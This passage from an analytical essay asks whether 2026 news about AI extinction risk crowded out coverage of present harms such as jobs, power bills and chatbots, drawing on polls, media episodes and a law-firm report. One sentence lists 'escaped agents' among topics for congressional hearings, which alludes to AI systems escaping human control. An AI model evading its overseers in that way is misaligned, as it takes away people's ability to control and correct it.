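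Concern about extinction and about other harms had also risen together before. YouGov found that in 2025 more people worried about the end of the human race, more expected AI to harm society, and slightly more were very concerned about particular effects. But over the same months, fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. Extinction stories probably didn't cause this drop, since the expectation of job losses then rose steeply in Quinnipiac's polls while extinction remained in the news.

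None of this can show what editors did with limited space. Suppose an evening newscast has 20 minutes for news and normally gives AI two of them. If a report on extinction takes those two minutes, it crowds out the report on power bills, even if viewers remain as worried about power bills as before. If the editor instead gives AI four minutes, both reports can run, and the dropped story may be about a hurricane. The extinction report then takes no airtime from other AI harms, and may even increase attention to them because viewers hear more about AI overall.

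A programme can face the same choice when it picks the topic of an episode. On 19 September, the public radio show On the Media, which covers journalism, took up the extinction dispute in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). It could have spent that week on how reporters handle chatbot suicides, and listeners would never know what the producers had put aside. To find out whether extinction coverage crowded out other harms, researchers would need to sort the autumn's stories by type of harm, week by week, and compare them with the preceding months. The method that Allaham and colleagues used for 2022–24 would be a reasonable start, although it would need a better way to identify cyberattacks, which matter a great deal in this period.

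The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. Extinction had dominated national television less than two months before the vote, but it did not displace these present harms, which voters could connect to their own households.

Legislative time is a weaker test of crowding out for this period. Members of Congress normally spend much of October in an election year campaigning at home, so there were few hearings for extinction coverage to displace. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of its agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A committee that can hold only a few hearings will have to choose among escaped agents, data centres and chatbots.

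Extinction stories could also discredit other causes. Bode complains that Trump deliberately lumps the doomsday warnings together with complaints about pollution, energy use and lost work so that he can dismiss them all at once. A voter who finds the extinction claim absurd might then stop listening to a neighbour who objects to a data centre. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading catastrophic headlines did not reduce average concern about AI risks, which is some evidence against this effect. But the experiments did not test how people respond when a president they support tells them that the critics are all the same.
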